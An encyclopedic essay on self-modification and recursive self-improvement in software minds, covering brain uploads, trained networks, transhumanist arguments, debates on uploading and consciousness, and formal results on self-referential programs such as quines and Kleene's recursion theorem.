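# Self-modification and iterative self-improvement in software-based minds

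## What a software mind is and what changing itself can mean

A software mind is a mind whose working state is data and whose activity is a running program. Unlike a human brain, it could be copied, paused and restarted, or restored to an earlier state. In principle, it could also read and rewrite the program that produces its thinking. Computer scientists, philosophers and transhumanists (who favour using technology to extend human abilities) have argued for decades about what would follow. They disagree about whether such a mind could understand itself well enough to make useful changes, whether it would still want the same things afterwards, and whether each improvement would make the next one easier to find. They are also often discussing different kinds of mind, or using "self-improvement" to mean different things.

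### Emulated brains, designed programs and trained networks

An upload, or emulation, is a software mind that engineers would make by scanning a particular brain and reproducing its processing on a computer. A hand-designed program reasons by rules that people wrote, so a skilled reader of the source code can tell what each part is for. People also choose the layout of a trained network, but an automatic procedure adjusts its millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, until the outputs are good. Nobody can simply read off what those numbers mean. Today's large language models are trained networks, and a language-model agent is a program that lets such a model act through tools over many steps, for instance by searching files, running code and writing notes. Of the three kinds of software mind, only trained networks have anything like general ability today.

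All three allow operations that a brain does not. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) supposed that engineers would give uploads extra wiring through which a machine could easily read out the current brain state and write in another. Most of the other operations depend on this ability to read and write states. A snapshot is a complete saved state of a software mind, from which it can start again. If the snapshot is written into new hardware after an accident, it produces a restored copy, a mind with no memory of anything that happened after the snapshot. If it is written in while the original is still running, there are two identical minds, which diverge as their experiences differ. A mind can also travel by having its snapshot sent over a communication line. An operator can pause the mind by halting the program, and on resuming, the mind would notice the gap only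 by looking at a clock. Faster hardware changes the rate of subjective time, which is time as the mind experiences it. An upload running at ten times the speed of a brain experiences ten days in one calendar day.

A restored copy has to find out from the outside world what it has missed. Earlier copies can help by leaving records outside their own minds, such as notes, data or tools, for later copies to use. Researchers can already run experiments on a similar case, a language-model agent that begins each task afresh and reads a file of notes.

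### Porting a brain without understanding it

A machine could read out an upload's whole state without anyone understanding what the state means. Hanson's account of how to make an upload relies on this. Researchers first pick out small brain units, such as synapses (the junctions between nerve cells), single cells or clusters of cells, that have few internal states and few ways of affecting one another. They then find a rule *f* for each type of unit, so that if unit *i* is in state *s<sub>i</sub>* and receives signals *x<sub>i</sub>* from the units connected to it, its next state is *f*(*s<sub>i</sub>*, *x<sub>i</sub>*). They learn the rules from laboratory work, and the states and connections from taking apart one particular brain. If the rules are good enough, a computer that runs all the units together should respond to the world as the original brain would, although no one could say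 how the whole produces the response.

Hanson compares this to porting software, which means moving an existing program to a new machine. A programmer who knows the program's language can port it without knowing why it works, but would need that knowledge to write a new program with the same abilities. Hanson expects a workable *f* to exist because ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, and because brain states survive small disturbances. He concedes that the rule may be hard to find, and he thinks an upload that failed on a detail such as the hormonal regulation of emotion would probably go mad or attempt suicide.

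An upload trying to modify itself would start with access to every number that makes up its mind, but no documentation. It could look up how one synapse affects the next cell and still not know what the circuit was for. A trained network would be in much the same position, while a hand-designed program could at least read its programmers' comments.

The argument also depends on emulating the brain at the right level of detail. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) write in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that a central unresolved question is which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Besides neurons and synapses, it may need glial cells, hormones and the many chemicals that adjust how circuits respond.

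Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing their internal causes at a chosen level of detail. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, the model will probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* uses the example of a Commodore 64 emulator, which runs the old computer's programs unmodified because it recreates the instruction set and timing. The distinction matters for self-modification because a diary model has none of the writer's memories to edit, only habits of phrasing.

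### Brain emulation in late 2026

No one has yet uploaded an animal, as Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, written after a wave of online stunts with fly-brain models. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of its wiring since 1986. Models built on that map reproduce a few of the worm's behaviours, but nobody has managed to emulate its brain activity. Davy Deng, a doctoral student quoted in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, concludes that a wiring diagram alone holds too little information. The fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, has also been completely mapped. A 2024 model based on that map gave every neuron identical electrical properties and set the strength of each connection to the number of synapses times a single constant, yet it reproduced parts of the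 fly's feeding and grooming responses. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems joined this model to a simulated body and announced that it had uploaded a fly. But its own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), acknowledges that learning, hormonal change and internal state are largely missing, that the engineers chose by hand how brain signals steer the body, and that separately trained controllers do the walking. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, a group at the University of Washington then trained a system built on the worm's wiring to walk a fly's body, so a walking fly is weak evidence that anyone has reproduced a fly's brain. For self-modification, the lack of learning is the more serious gap, because a brain model whose connections never change could not remember having modified itself.

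The mouse, with about 70 million neurons, is the next target, and estimates for mapping its brain vary widely. The Wellcome Trust calculated in 2023 that the work would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging, plus $7–21 billion for people to correct the automatic tracing. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by a co-author of the emulation report, now estimates about five years and $100 million, thanks to tissue that swells for easier imaging, protein labels that give neurons distinct colours, and automated proofreading. The McGovern Institute estimates 10 to 15 years. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon Systems plans to have a working mouse emulation within two years. The essay's $100 million estimate deserves some caution because it allows less than $1.50 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues put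 the cost of reconstructing one neuron at $16,500 for the original worm map and roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work, so the price would have to fall about seventyfold again. A map is also only the start of an emulation. For the human brain, the image data alone would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). The largest human-scale attempt, at Fudan University in 2024, ran 86 billion simulated neurons at 1/120th of natural speed, with wiring that the researchers extrapolated from an MRI scan. The essay finds it plausible that its readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer, but until then, claims about what uploaded people could do to themselves rest on argument.

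### Modification, improvement and recursive improvement

Self-modification is a change a mind makes to the program, parameters or stored state that produce its thinking. Self-improvement is self-modification that makes the mind better at a stated task. Recursive self-improvement also makes the mind better at finding further improvements. These definitions follow the three levels that Roman Yampolskiy set out for programs in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015).

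At Yampolskiy's lowest level, modification, a program alters its own code but keeps the same algorithm. Weak self-improvement covers programs that tune themselves, such as genetic algorithms, which breed and select better settings against a fixed measure of success. Typically one component optimises another without improving itself, and the gains shrink once the easy ones have been made. Strong, or recursive, self-improvement requires each version to be better than the last at producing its own replacement, so the program might repeatedly replace its algorithm with a different one. Yampolskiy knew of no working example in 2015 and regarded even the possibility as unproven.

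The definition includes the phrase "some stated task" because no single score measures a mind's overall ability. A sorting program improves if it sorts faster or uses less memory. Yampolskiy notes that a general mind may get better in one field and worse in another, which makes it hard to say whether the new version is better overall. He suggests IQ tests for machines as an approximation, but such a test is also just one task, and a mind could improve at it while getting worse at something its owner cared about more.

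His account also builds a prediction into a definition. He describes a truly recursive system as one that would escape diminishing returns, with each improvement larger than the last. But a mind could get better at finding improvements every round and still slow down, if the remaining improvements became harder to find faster than its skill grew. The intelligence explosion, the runaway growth of ability that the mathematician I. J. Good conjectured in the 1960s, requires skill to grow faster than that difficulty, and recursion alone does not guarantee this.

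### The layers a mind could change

Two self-modifications that produce the same gain can carry very different risks, depending on which part of the mind they change. The layers below are listed roughly from shallow to deep.

| Layer | In an upload | In a hand-designed program | In a trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | Running speed, simulated hormone levels | Time limits, depth of search | Computation allowed per answer |
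| Memory | Synapse strengths that hold particular experiences | Stored facts and past results | The text it is currently working on |
| Parameters | Synapse strengths and firing thresholds generally | Numerical weights in its rules | The trained weights |
| Architecture | Which neurons exist and how they connect | Algorithms and modules | Number and arrangement of layers |
| Procedure for making changes | The rules by which synapses change, plus any editing tools and tests | The part that proposes and checks rewrites | Training method, training data and tests |
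| Goals | Spread across circuits for emotion and motivation | Possibly an explicit utility function | Tendencies that training has left in the weights |

The layers can be cleanly separated only in a hand-designed program. In an upload, memories and skills both consist largely of synapse strengths, so editing a skill could accidentally damage a memory. The difference is clearest for goals. A designer can give a program a utility function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is to the program, and can then check whether a new version still has the same rule. A brain has no equivalent line of code. Uploads and trained networks are therefore more open to value drift, which is unintended change in what a mind wants, accumulated over successive modifications or copies.

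Recursion depends on the layer that contains the procedure for making changes. A better memory helps with whatever the mind is doing, while a better way of proposing and testing changes helps with every later change. Mistakes also carry forward, because a faulty test keeps letting faulty versions through. Yampolskiy therefore asks, but does not settle, whether some parts, in particular the goals and the module that verifies new code, would have to stay fixed across generations, like the stretches of DNA that related species share almost unaltered. Keeping the verifier unchanged prevents the mind from replacing it with a worse one, but it also preserves any mistakes in the original.

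### Hard cases

The term "self-modification" is more useful if it is reserved for changes that a mind selects and applies to its own machinery, while changes that the mind's ordinary operation brings about through experience are called learning. Otherwise all learning would count as self-modification, and the term would distinguish nothing. When a student learns algebra, her synapses change and she can solve problems she couldn't solve before, but she chose only to study, not which synapses to alter. An upload who works through the same textbook is also learning, even though the results are stored in a file. If she first raised the rate at which her simulated synapses change, she would be modifying herself and then learning. The boundary is blurred in places, since a student who takes a stimulant before an exam is arguably adjusting a setting. Learning can also compound, as when algebra makes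 it possible to learn most later mathematics, including the mathematics that people use to design learning machines.

Some computer viruses rewrite their own code each time they spread, so that detection software no longer recognises them. Yampolskiy puts these at the level of modification, since the code looks different but the algorithm does the same thing as before. Rewriting maintains the virus's ability to evade detection, which would otherwise decay, but doesn't improve it, because the new version evades detection about as well as the old one did before anyone had catalogued it. The payload and the method of rewriting don't improve either.

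An optimising compiler is harder to classify. It produces faster versions of other programs, and it can also be run on itself. Yampolskiy's illustrative figures are a gain of perhaps 20 per cent on the first pass, 3 per cent on the second, and nothing after a few more. The gains stop because an optimising compiler has to preserve what a program does, so the faster compiler applies the same optimisations as the slower one, only sooner. Once they have all been applied to its own code, it cannot speed itself up any further. This is self-improvement, and in one sense the compiler has also become better at improving programs, since it now optimises them in less time. But it cannot find an optimisation that its earlier version would have missed. For self-improvement to continue, the changed mind has to be able to find improvements that its predecessor could not.

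Suppose an upload moves to hardware ten times faster. It finishes ten times as much work in a day, but its program, parameters and memories are unchanged, so by the definition above it has not modified itself. Yampolskiy likewise does not count extra memory or faster processors as recursive improvement, because they do not make the system better at improving itself. The system would have to engineer a faster kind of memory rather than buy more of the existing kind. Speed can still lead to new improvements if the work is mostly thinking. The compiler has a fixed set of tricks and would only get through them sooner, but a person with ten years to think may come up with something that would not have occurred to her in one. Hanson points out that the rest of the world, including its computers, seems slow to a fast upload. This upload would experience an hour-long calculation on an outside machine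 as a ten-hour wait.

In the last case, a team of AI systems does research and trains a new model, but no member of the team changes. The new model has its own parameters and perhaps its own architecture. It counts as a successor, the modified version that takes over from the version that designed or approved it, only if it replaces the team or joins it. If it then trains a better model than the team could have trained, the line of systems is improving recursively, although no individual in it ever modified itself. Yampolskiy calls this indirect recursive improvement. In the direct kind, one system makes all the changes to itself. He also applies the indirect label to mixed teams of people and machines, but adds that this is hardly self-improvement while the people stay as they were. Even the direct kind raises a doubt about the word "self", since little or none of the original code would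 be left after enough rewrites. Yampolskiy suggests dropping the word and speaking of a system that builds a different system, better than itself at achieving the same goals. That description works for a program with an explicit utility function, but an uploaded person would presumably also want to know whether she would still exist afterwards.

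## How transhumanists connected uploading with self-improvement

Transhumanists have wanted to become software both to go on living and to become more capable than a brain allows. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1986) gave both reasons in *Dualism Through Reductionism*. He expected superintelligent machines to overtake people in every field and shut them out of the interesting developments, unless people kept up by adopting the technologies of thought themselves. He also saw an advantage in backups, which would make permanent death very unlikely. Over the next two decades, other writers built a general case for redesigning oneself, but they said much less about how an upload would know what to change.

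### Moravec's transfer

In Moravec's scenario, a patient lies awake while a robot surgeon opens the skull and examines a clump of about 100 neurons near the surface of the brain. The surgeon scans the clump, writes a program that models its behaviour, and runs the program on a small part of a computer beside the patient. Fine connections give the program the same inputs as the neurons, so the patient and the surgeon can check the model against the living tissue. Tiny relays then let the patient switch from the neurons to the program by pressing a button. If pressing and releasing it makes no difference, the surgeon makes the new connection permanent, removes the clump and moves on to the next. By the end, the whole mind runs on the computer, and the patient has never lost consciousness.

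The patient then turns a control from slow to fast and thinks a thousand times faster. Moravec adds that the patient can also "examine, modify, improve and extend" herself, because a machine can read out and alter the program. He gives this one sentence and writes more about merging memories, which he expects people to trade until each of them mostly remembers other people's experiences. He writes that merging would be possible if people understood mind programs well enough. He attaches no such condition to self-improvement, although a patient who wanted to improve a skill would also need to know which parts of her program produced it.

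Moravec describes one kind of rewriting in detail. During the operation, the surgeon sometimes combines several clump programs into one that does the same job more efficiently, and afterwards a computer could reorganise the whole program beyond recognition. Moravec argues that the person stays intact because the new program is mathematically equivalent to the old one. But as with the optimising compiler, an equivalent program can only run faster or use fewer resources, while better judgement would require a program that does something different.

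Moravec also retells Vernor Vinge's story *True Names*, in which an old woman who is becoming senile writes computer routines to replace her abilities as she loses them. She knows what each routine does because she wrote it, whereas Moravec's patient would not know what the parts of her own program do.

Moravec also did not think that uploads would stay free to choose their improvements. Competitors would keep raising the standard, so anyone who wanted to survive would have to change in ways she had not chosen. He concluded that in the very long run it would make no difference whether machines carried on the human heritage alone or together with uploaded people. This is awkward for someone who uploads in order to survive, because the upgrades slowly replace her even though backups protect her from sudden death. Moravec accepted this result and recommended embracing the change.

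### Self-transformation as a principle and a right

The Extropians, whom Telepolis' *From Human to Posthuman* describes as the most organised group of transhumanists, adopted self-improvement as a principle when uploading was not yet possible. The August 1992 version of their principles, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, commits them to continual moral, intellectual and physical self-improvement. In *The Extropian Principles*, the philosopher Max More (1996) lists methods that include brain-enhancing chemicals, meditation, accelerated learning and, soon, links between nerves and computers.

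Max More names uploading as one long-term way to conquer death. He separately predicts that posthumans, the beings that people would turn themselves into, will be "self-programming" and potentially immortal. He doesn't claim that uploading would make them self-programming, but his readers could easily make the connection. He recommended Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. The movement's journal, *Extropy*, published a longer discussion of self-transformation in its tenth issue and Hanson's essay on uploads in 1994.

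In *Morphological Freedom*, which began as a talk in 2001, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg (2013) argues that people have a right to change themselves. He starts from the rights to life and to the pursuit of happiness, which are worth little without the freedom to act. That freedom is worth little if other people control one's body, and a person whose happiness depends on changing her body needs to be free to change it. Sandberg extends this to the brain, because forbidding a change in brain structure also forbids the mental states it would allow. The right is negative, so nobody may prevent the change or force it on her, but nobody has to help her make it. For an upload, protection from forced changes might matter more than permission to make her own, since whoever controlled her computer could alter her brain state.

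Sandberg limits his argument to informed, consenting adults and sets aside deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems as a troublesome special case. This is a large exception for a software mind. An upload who edits her own desires may also change whether she would have agreed to the edit, so she could consent beforehand and disapprove afterwards, or the reverse.

People could have a right to change themselves even if changing would not be good for them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped shape the *Transhumanist FAQ* of 1999 with More and Sandberg, considered whether changing would be good. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity (healthy lifespan, cognition or emotion) far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. He claims that some posthuman lives would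 be very good, and that for most people there is some way of becoming posthuman that could be good for them.

Part of his evidence is what people already want. He observes that gifted musicians seem at least as eager as anyone else to become more musical, and they are in the best position to judge what the extra ability is worth. He admits that this evidence is anecdotal, and that they may have become gifted because they wanted it so badly. What people say about such wishes is also unreliable. In a survey he cites, only 27 per cent of respondents wanted to live to 100 or beyond, but 64 per cent thought that doing so would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking, alcohol or stress.

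Bostrom also argues that posthumans could have far more kinds of thoughts, emotions and lives than humans can, and that it would be surprising if the small human range already contained all the best ones. He compares humanity to a tribe that has never left its valley. But the larger range must contain more bad lives too, and Bostrom agrees that some posthuman lives would be wretched. The argument supports exploring carefully, but it doesn't help an upload tell a good change from a bad one. Bostrom sets aside feasibility, cost and risk. His case doesn't depend on uploading, since a drug that stopped ageing could also make someone posthuman by his definition.

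### The shared argument

None of these writers sets out the whole argument for self-improvement through uploading, but between them they support something like this:

1. A mind is a pattern of processing, so a computer that runs the same processing has the same mind.
2. The computer holds the pattern as data, which someone can edit.
3. Some edits would extend the mind's abilities.
4. The person whose mind it is has reason to want those edits.

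Moravec supplies the first two premises and Bostrom most of the fourth, while Sandberg adds that nobody has the right to forbid the edits. The third premise gets little attention because it looks obvious. Some of the possible changes to a brain's connections must improve its owner's memory. But an upload could benefit from these changes only if someone could find them, which is a much stronger claim than that they exist.

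### Is a mind a pattern of processing?

Moravec defends the first premise by comparing a person to a message. The sentence "I am not jelly" remains the same message as it travels from his brain through a keyboard to thousands of printed books. He thinks a person is likewise a pattern, and the tissue is "mere jelly". The comparison illustrates his view but does little to support it, because critics of uploading deny that a mind consists of information the way a message does.

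One such critic, Flux, gave a lecture at the Medical University of Vienna in February 2026, published as *The myth of mind uploading* (2026). Flux mainly argues that believers in uploading mistake a description of the brain for the brain itself, an error that the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead called the fallacy of misplaced concreteness. In Flux's account, a living brain is a continuous tangle of chemical, electrical and mechanical events. Scientists can describe some of this as rule-based processing, but the description leaves most of it out, and a computer would run only the description. Flux adds that no experiment could test whether minds are computations, and that the idea revives the dualism of mind and body.

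The complaint about dualism would not have troubled Moravec, who put the word in his title and thought that a mind's ability to move between machines gave it an identity separate from them. The complaint about testing applies to both sides, because nobody has an instrument that detects consciousness, so an experiment could not show that only living tissue produces it either.

In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) gives the best-known defence of the first premise. As a functionalist about consciousness, he thinks it depends on how a system's parts affect one another, not on what they are made of. He grants that no one can explain how silicon could be conscious, but points out that no one can explain how neurons are conscious either. He then asks what would happen to someone whose neurons were replaced one at a time by computing elements with exactly the same inputs and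 outputs. This is essentially Moravec's operation, which the lecturer traces to Moravec's 1988 book, though the 1986 article already describes it.

Chalmers considers three outcomes:

- Consciousness might vanish suddenly. In that case there would be one tiny part whose replacement switched it off, which he finds extremely unlikely.
- It might fade. The person would lose colours or sounds from her experience while behaving as before and insisting that nothing had changed, so she would be badly wrong about her own mind.
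- It might stay throughout, which Chalmers considers by far the most plausible outcome. A complete upload would then be conscious too.

People often object that a simulated brain would not be conscious, just as a simulated rainstorm is not wet. Chalmers replies that some properties depend only on organisation, which is why a simulated computer is still a computer. He takes the replacement argument to show that consciousness is one of these properties.

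Chalmers's argument assumes that replacement parts could behave like the originals, and he acknowledges that computers could not supply such parts if neurons did something that no computer can calculate. The Vienna lecturer compares the argument to the Ship of Theseus, whose rotten planks the Athenians replaced one by one. The lecturer argues that new planks work as well as old ones because a ship is a machine with separate parts and a definite job. If neurons are too entangled with their surroundings to count as separate parts, a surgeon could not swap them like planks. But this is partly a practical problem, since a model could include the surroundings too. The objection rules out uploading in principle only if no level of detail would be enough.

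Even if the replacement parts worked perfectly, a critic could hold that experience fades without the person noticing. Her testimony could not settle the matter, because parts that reproduce her behaviour also reproduce what she says about herself. Moravec's button has the same weakness, since the patient would report no difference either way. Chalmers thinks this view would be hard to take seriously once people had partly uploaded friends and relatives, but he concedes that it remains logically possible.

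Not all four premises require an upload to be conscious. Hanson claims only that an upload would act like the original, which is enough for his forecasts about work and wages. A program that acted like a person but felt nothing could still read its own state, edit it and get better at its tasks. But someone who uploaded to enjoy those improvements would gain nothing, because such a program could not enjoy them.

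### Mindfiles and notes

If the pattern is what matters, it might be possible to recover a person without scanning her brain. Moravec imagined a computer, worn like a pair of glasses, that would watch its owner for decades and learn to predict her every response. It would eventually fool her friends on the telephone, and after her death it would take over her life in a mechanical body. In the Terasem movement's terms, a "mindfile" is a detailed collection of data about a person, and "mindware" is the future software that would turn it into a conscious mind.

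Turchin (2018), in *Digital Immortality*, hopes that a superintelligent AI will carry out such reconstructions, which he regards as plan C, after life extension and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later). His strict standard is that the copy should differ from the original by no more than a person changes in one night's sleep, which he roughly estimates at 0.1 per cent of her personal data. His milder standard allows a difference as large as forgetting the last year. He admits that the nightly figure needs more research. Even an exact figure would be hard to apply, because friends who compared the copy with the records would be testing only what the records contain. The longest diary Turchin knows of has an entry for every five minutes over decades, yet takes up only 180 megabytes.

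Mindfiles also became linked with self-improvement. The inventor and transhumanist Ray Kurzweil has kept boxes of his late father's letters and hopes to build a replica of him. Turchin quotes Kurzweil's claim that the replica would be "more like my father than my father would be" if he had lived. Turchin develops this into the idea of a "better me", which would combine a person's best traits from different times in her life and follow instructions she had left for her own improvement. She would choose the changes, but someone else would make them, so this is not self-modification in the sense used here. It would also be hard to tell an improvement from a mistake. If the replica of Kurzweil's father were more patient than his letters suggest, no one could be sure whether the software had improved him or got him wrong.

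A restored copy uses records differently. Her snapshot already contains her whole mind, so if she loses her notes she is the same person but less well informed, whereas losing a mindfile leaves nothing from which to rebuild anyone. A false entry in a mindfile could also become a memory that the reconstructed person has no reason to doubt, while a restored copy can check or reject a false entry in her notes. The same diary could serve either purpose, depending on whether a mind already exists to read it.

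### Redesigned people or copied people

Hanson thanked both Moravec and More for comments on his 1994 essay, but he expected uploading to change people much less than they did. His uploads can run fast and be copied, but their minds remain human. He notes that evolution mostly left the brain's old systems alone and added new modules around them. Substantial redesign, such as merging two copies or splitting off part of a mind, would have to wait until researchers understood the brain's high-level organisation. He thinks the era of uploads would then be over, and he does not try to forecast what would follow.

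Moravec and Hanson disagree mainly about when that understanding would arrive. Moravec lets his patient start improving herself as soon as the operation ends. But his surgeon, like Hanson's method of porting a brain, relies on purely local knowledge, so the patient is left with the same undocumented program. Given how both men expect uploads to be made, Hanson's conclusion that the understanding would come later is better supported.

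Moravec could reply that an upload would be able to study her mind under better conditions than any neuroscientist has had. She could inspect every signal and, at the speeds Moravec describes, would have a thousand years of subjective time in each calendar year. Hanson agrees that the upload era might seem very long to those living through it, but warns that after a few hundred or a thousand years of experience an upload might go mad or gradually lose the ability to learn. She could start again from an earlier snapshot, but she would keep only those later discoveries about her own mind that she had written down.

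## Can a mind understand its own workings?

An upload who studied her own mind for centuries could be seeking access, prediction or understanding. Access means being able to read the program and data that produce her thinking. Prediction means being able to work out in advance what they will do. Understanding means knowing why they do it, well enough to say which change would have which effect. She needs understanding if she wants to improve herself without relying on trial and error.

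Someone can know every rule a system follows without understanding why the rules have the effects they do. This can happen even with a single rule from arithmetic, and a brain follows far more. The rule halves a whole number if it is even, otherwise triples it and adds one, and then repeats with the result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Anyone can read the rule and work through the steps for a particular number. But mathematicians have struggled for decades to prove that every starting number reaches 1, and the vast number of cases that computers have checked don't explain why it should.

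### A program that holds its own description

According to a common objection, a mind could not even have full access to itself, because no system can contain a complete model of itself. The model would be part of the system, so it would have to include a model of the model, and so on without end. A perfect map of England laid out in England would have the same problem, since it would have to show itself with a smaller map drawn on it.

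For programs, the objection fails. A quine is a program that prints its own text exactly, without looking it up in a file. This one, in the programming language Python, is 41 characters long:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The part between the quotation marks is a template, stored under the name `c`. The instruction at the end fills in the template and prints the result. Python replaces `%r` with the text it receives, in quotation marks, and turns `%%` into a single `%`. Here that text is the template itself, so the output is `c = `, then the template in quotation marks, then `; print(c % c)`. Together, these reproduce the program. The program avoids the endless series of models because the template has a gap where its own text belongs, and the program fills that gap with the template.

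The mathematician John von Neumann had found the same solution in the late 1940s, when he wondered how a machine could build a copy of itself. His machine has a constructor that builds whatever a blueprint describes, a copier that duplicates blueprints without interpreting them, and a controller that runs the other two in order. The blueprint describes all three parts but not itself. The constructor builds a new machine from it, and the controller then attaches a duplicate of the blueprint. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, match each part of this machine to a part of a quine.

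Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, which dates from 1938, extends the result from printing to anything a program can compute. Let *f* be any procedure that takes the text of a program and always returns the text of a program. The theorem guarantees that there is some program *e* for which

*φ<sub>e</sub>* ≃ *φ<sub>f(e)</sub>*

where *φ<sub>e</sub>* is what program *e* computes, and ≃ means that the two programs behave alike on every input. Suppose, for example, that *f* turns any text into a program that prints the number of characters in that text. The theorem then promises a program that prints its own length, and a small change to the quine produces one:

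```
c = 'c = %r; print(len(c %% c))'; print(len(c % c))
```

The program rebuilds its own text as before, but counts the characters instead of printing them, and the count is 51. A programmer could replace the counting with any other computation, and the program would run it on its own text.

The general proof also works by giving a program its own text as input. For any program *u*, let *d*(*u*) be the program that runs *u* on *u*'s own text and then runs whatever program comes out. Let *v* be a program that turns any text *u* into *f*(*d*(*u*)), and let *e* be *d*(*v*). Then *e* runs *v* on *v*'s own text, which produces *f*(*d*(*v*)), and runs the result. Since *d*(*v*) is *e*, that result is *f*(*e*), so *e* behaves exactly as *f*(*e*) does.

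A software mind could therefore carry a complete description of itself, but this would roughly double its size. An upload would not need this technique, because she could open her own snapshot from ordinary storage. She could not hold all of it in her thoughts at once. Reading it would also change her, so the file would describe her as she was before she opened it.

### Predicting oneself

A program that has its own text can run it in a simulator, but the simulation falls behind. Suppose the simulator takes ten steps to imitate one. After a million steps, the program has simulated only the first 100,000 steps of its copy. If that copy has also been simulating itself, the copy inside it has reached step 10,000, and the copy at the sixth level has completed one step. The regress in the objection does occur here, but at any point in the run it has reached only a finite number of levels.

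The recursion theorem shows that no simulator, even one that takes shortcuts, can always finish early. Suppose a checker could determine, for any program and any number of steps *T*, whether the program would answer yes within *T* steps, and needed only half of *T* steps to do it. For a large *T*, we could then write a program that obtains its own text, runs the checker on it, and gives the opposite answer. The program would finish within *T* steps and the checker would be wrong about it, so no such checker can exist.

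This rules out a shortcut that works for every program, but many programs have shortcuts of their own. A program that adds up the numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time takes longer as *n* grows, while multiplying *n* by *n* + 1 and halving the result gives the same total almost at once. An upload might find similar shortcuts for parts of her mind, but she would have to discover each one separately, and the parts she cares about may not have any.

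Faster hardware would give her another way to predict her own behavior. She could run a restored copy of herself at ten times her own speed, put it in the situation she expected to face, and watch. She might learn that she was going to lose her temper at tomorrow's meeting, but not which circuits were responsible. The forecast would also stop describing her once she had heard it, because the copy had gone into its meeting without that warning.

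### Complete data without an explanation

Biologists mapped the wiring of the roundworm's brain decades ago, but the brain still puzzles them. Because a wiring diagram isn't a complete description, they may lack data, ideas, or both. The roundworm therefore doesn't prove that a complete description is not an explanation, though people often cite it as proof.

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording removed this ambiguity in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by studying a simulation of the 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early home computers and game consoles. They knew how all of its roughly 3,500 transistors were connected and could record the state of each one at every moment, so no data was missing. They treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours, and analysed the chip with methods that neuroscientists use on brains.

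In one test, Jonas and Kording disabled a single transistor at a time and checked which games would still start. Some transistors were necessary for just one game, such as *Donkey Kong*, but they had no particular connection to it. Each does a small general job, such as part of an addition, that only one of the games happened to need. A researcher who saw the same result in a brain might wrongly conclude that it had a *Donkey Kong* cell. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the picture on the screen, although an engineer would not describe their function in terms of brightness. The methods found plenty of structure in the data but did not lead to an engineer's account of the chip, in which it fetches instructions, decodes them and moves numbers between a few stores.

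Some of these methods may work better on brains than on the chip, because brains usually survive the loss of one cell. But the chip was easier to explain in another respect, because people had designed it and a short explanation certainly existed, while an evolved brain may have no such explanation. An upload who switched off her simulated neurons one by one would have data as good as Jonas and Kording's, and could be misled in the same way.

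### A self-improving program built like a quine

Zhang and colleagues ask what a system needs to keep improving without outside help. They start from von Neumann's remark that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build equally or more complex ones. They conjecture that self-improvement has a similar threshold, and suggest that a system crosses it through introspection, which they define as a system's ability to simulate its own operation.

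Their construction chains three procedures together. The first, *f<sub>T</sub>*, simulates a program for at most *T* steps and records what happens. An evaluator *V* turns the recording into a verdict, for instance a score, and a modifier *M* uses the verdict to write a changed version of the program's text. Applying the recursion theorem to the whole chain gives a program *ω* that runs all three on itself:

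*φ<sub>ω</sub>* ≃ *φ<sub>M(V(f<sub>T</sub>(ω)))</sub>*

*ω* outputs the text of its successor, which can then output the text of its own successor. Like a quine, *ω* consists of a body that does the work and a description of that body. Whenever the modifier edits the body, it also writes a new description to match.

The code that does the editing is the hardest part to edit, because a mistake halfway through could leave the program unable to continue. In Zhang and colleagues' solution, the program first writes the new editing code into an unused part of itself, then changes the setting that determines where its successor starts running, and finally overwrites the old code, which is idle by then.

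The construction requires strong assumptions. The program must be finite and self-contained, and all three procedures must always finish, which is why the simulation stops after *T* steps. Under these assumptions, Zhang and colleagues prove that some series of modifications can turn such a program into any program text. They also prove that a self-contained program with this complete power over itself must have a body, a description of the body, and an interpreter that can read the description. They do not prove that the modifications improve the program, and they note that no general procedure could decide whether a change is an improvement.

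A program needs little insight to be able to reach every text. One lemma uses a modifier that tries every possible content for the free part of the program, shortest first, while the evaluator accepts everything. Such a program would eventually write a brilliant version of that part, but it would also write a vast number of useless ones and have no way of telling them apart. Introspection in this formal sense therefore provides access and a limited kind of prediction, but not understanding. An upload with engineers, outside storage and a second computer would not be self-contained, so the theorem does not show that she would need to carry a description of herself.

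Zhang and colleagues then review experiments on current language models and conclude that these show only "quasi-introspection", meaning partial and unreliable self-knowledge. Models can estimate fairly well which questions they will answer correctly. Researchers disagree about whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model could. Models often miss their own mistakes, and when they revise their own work, the gains usually level off within a few rounds.

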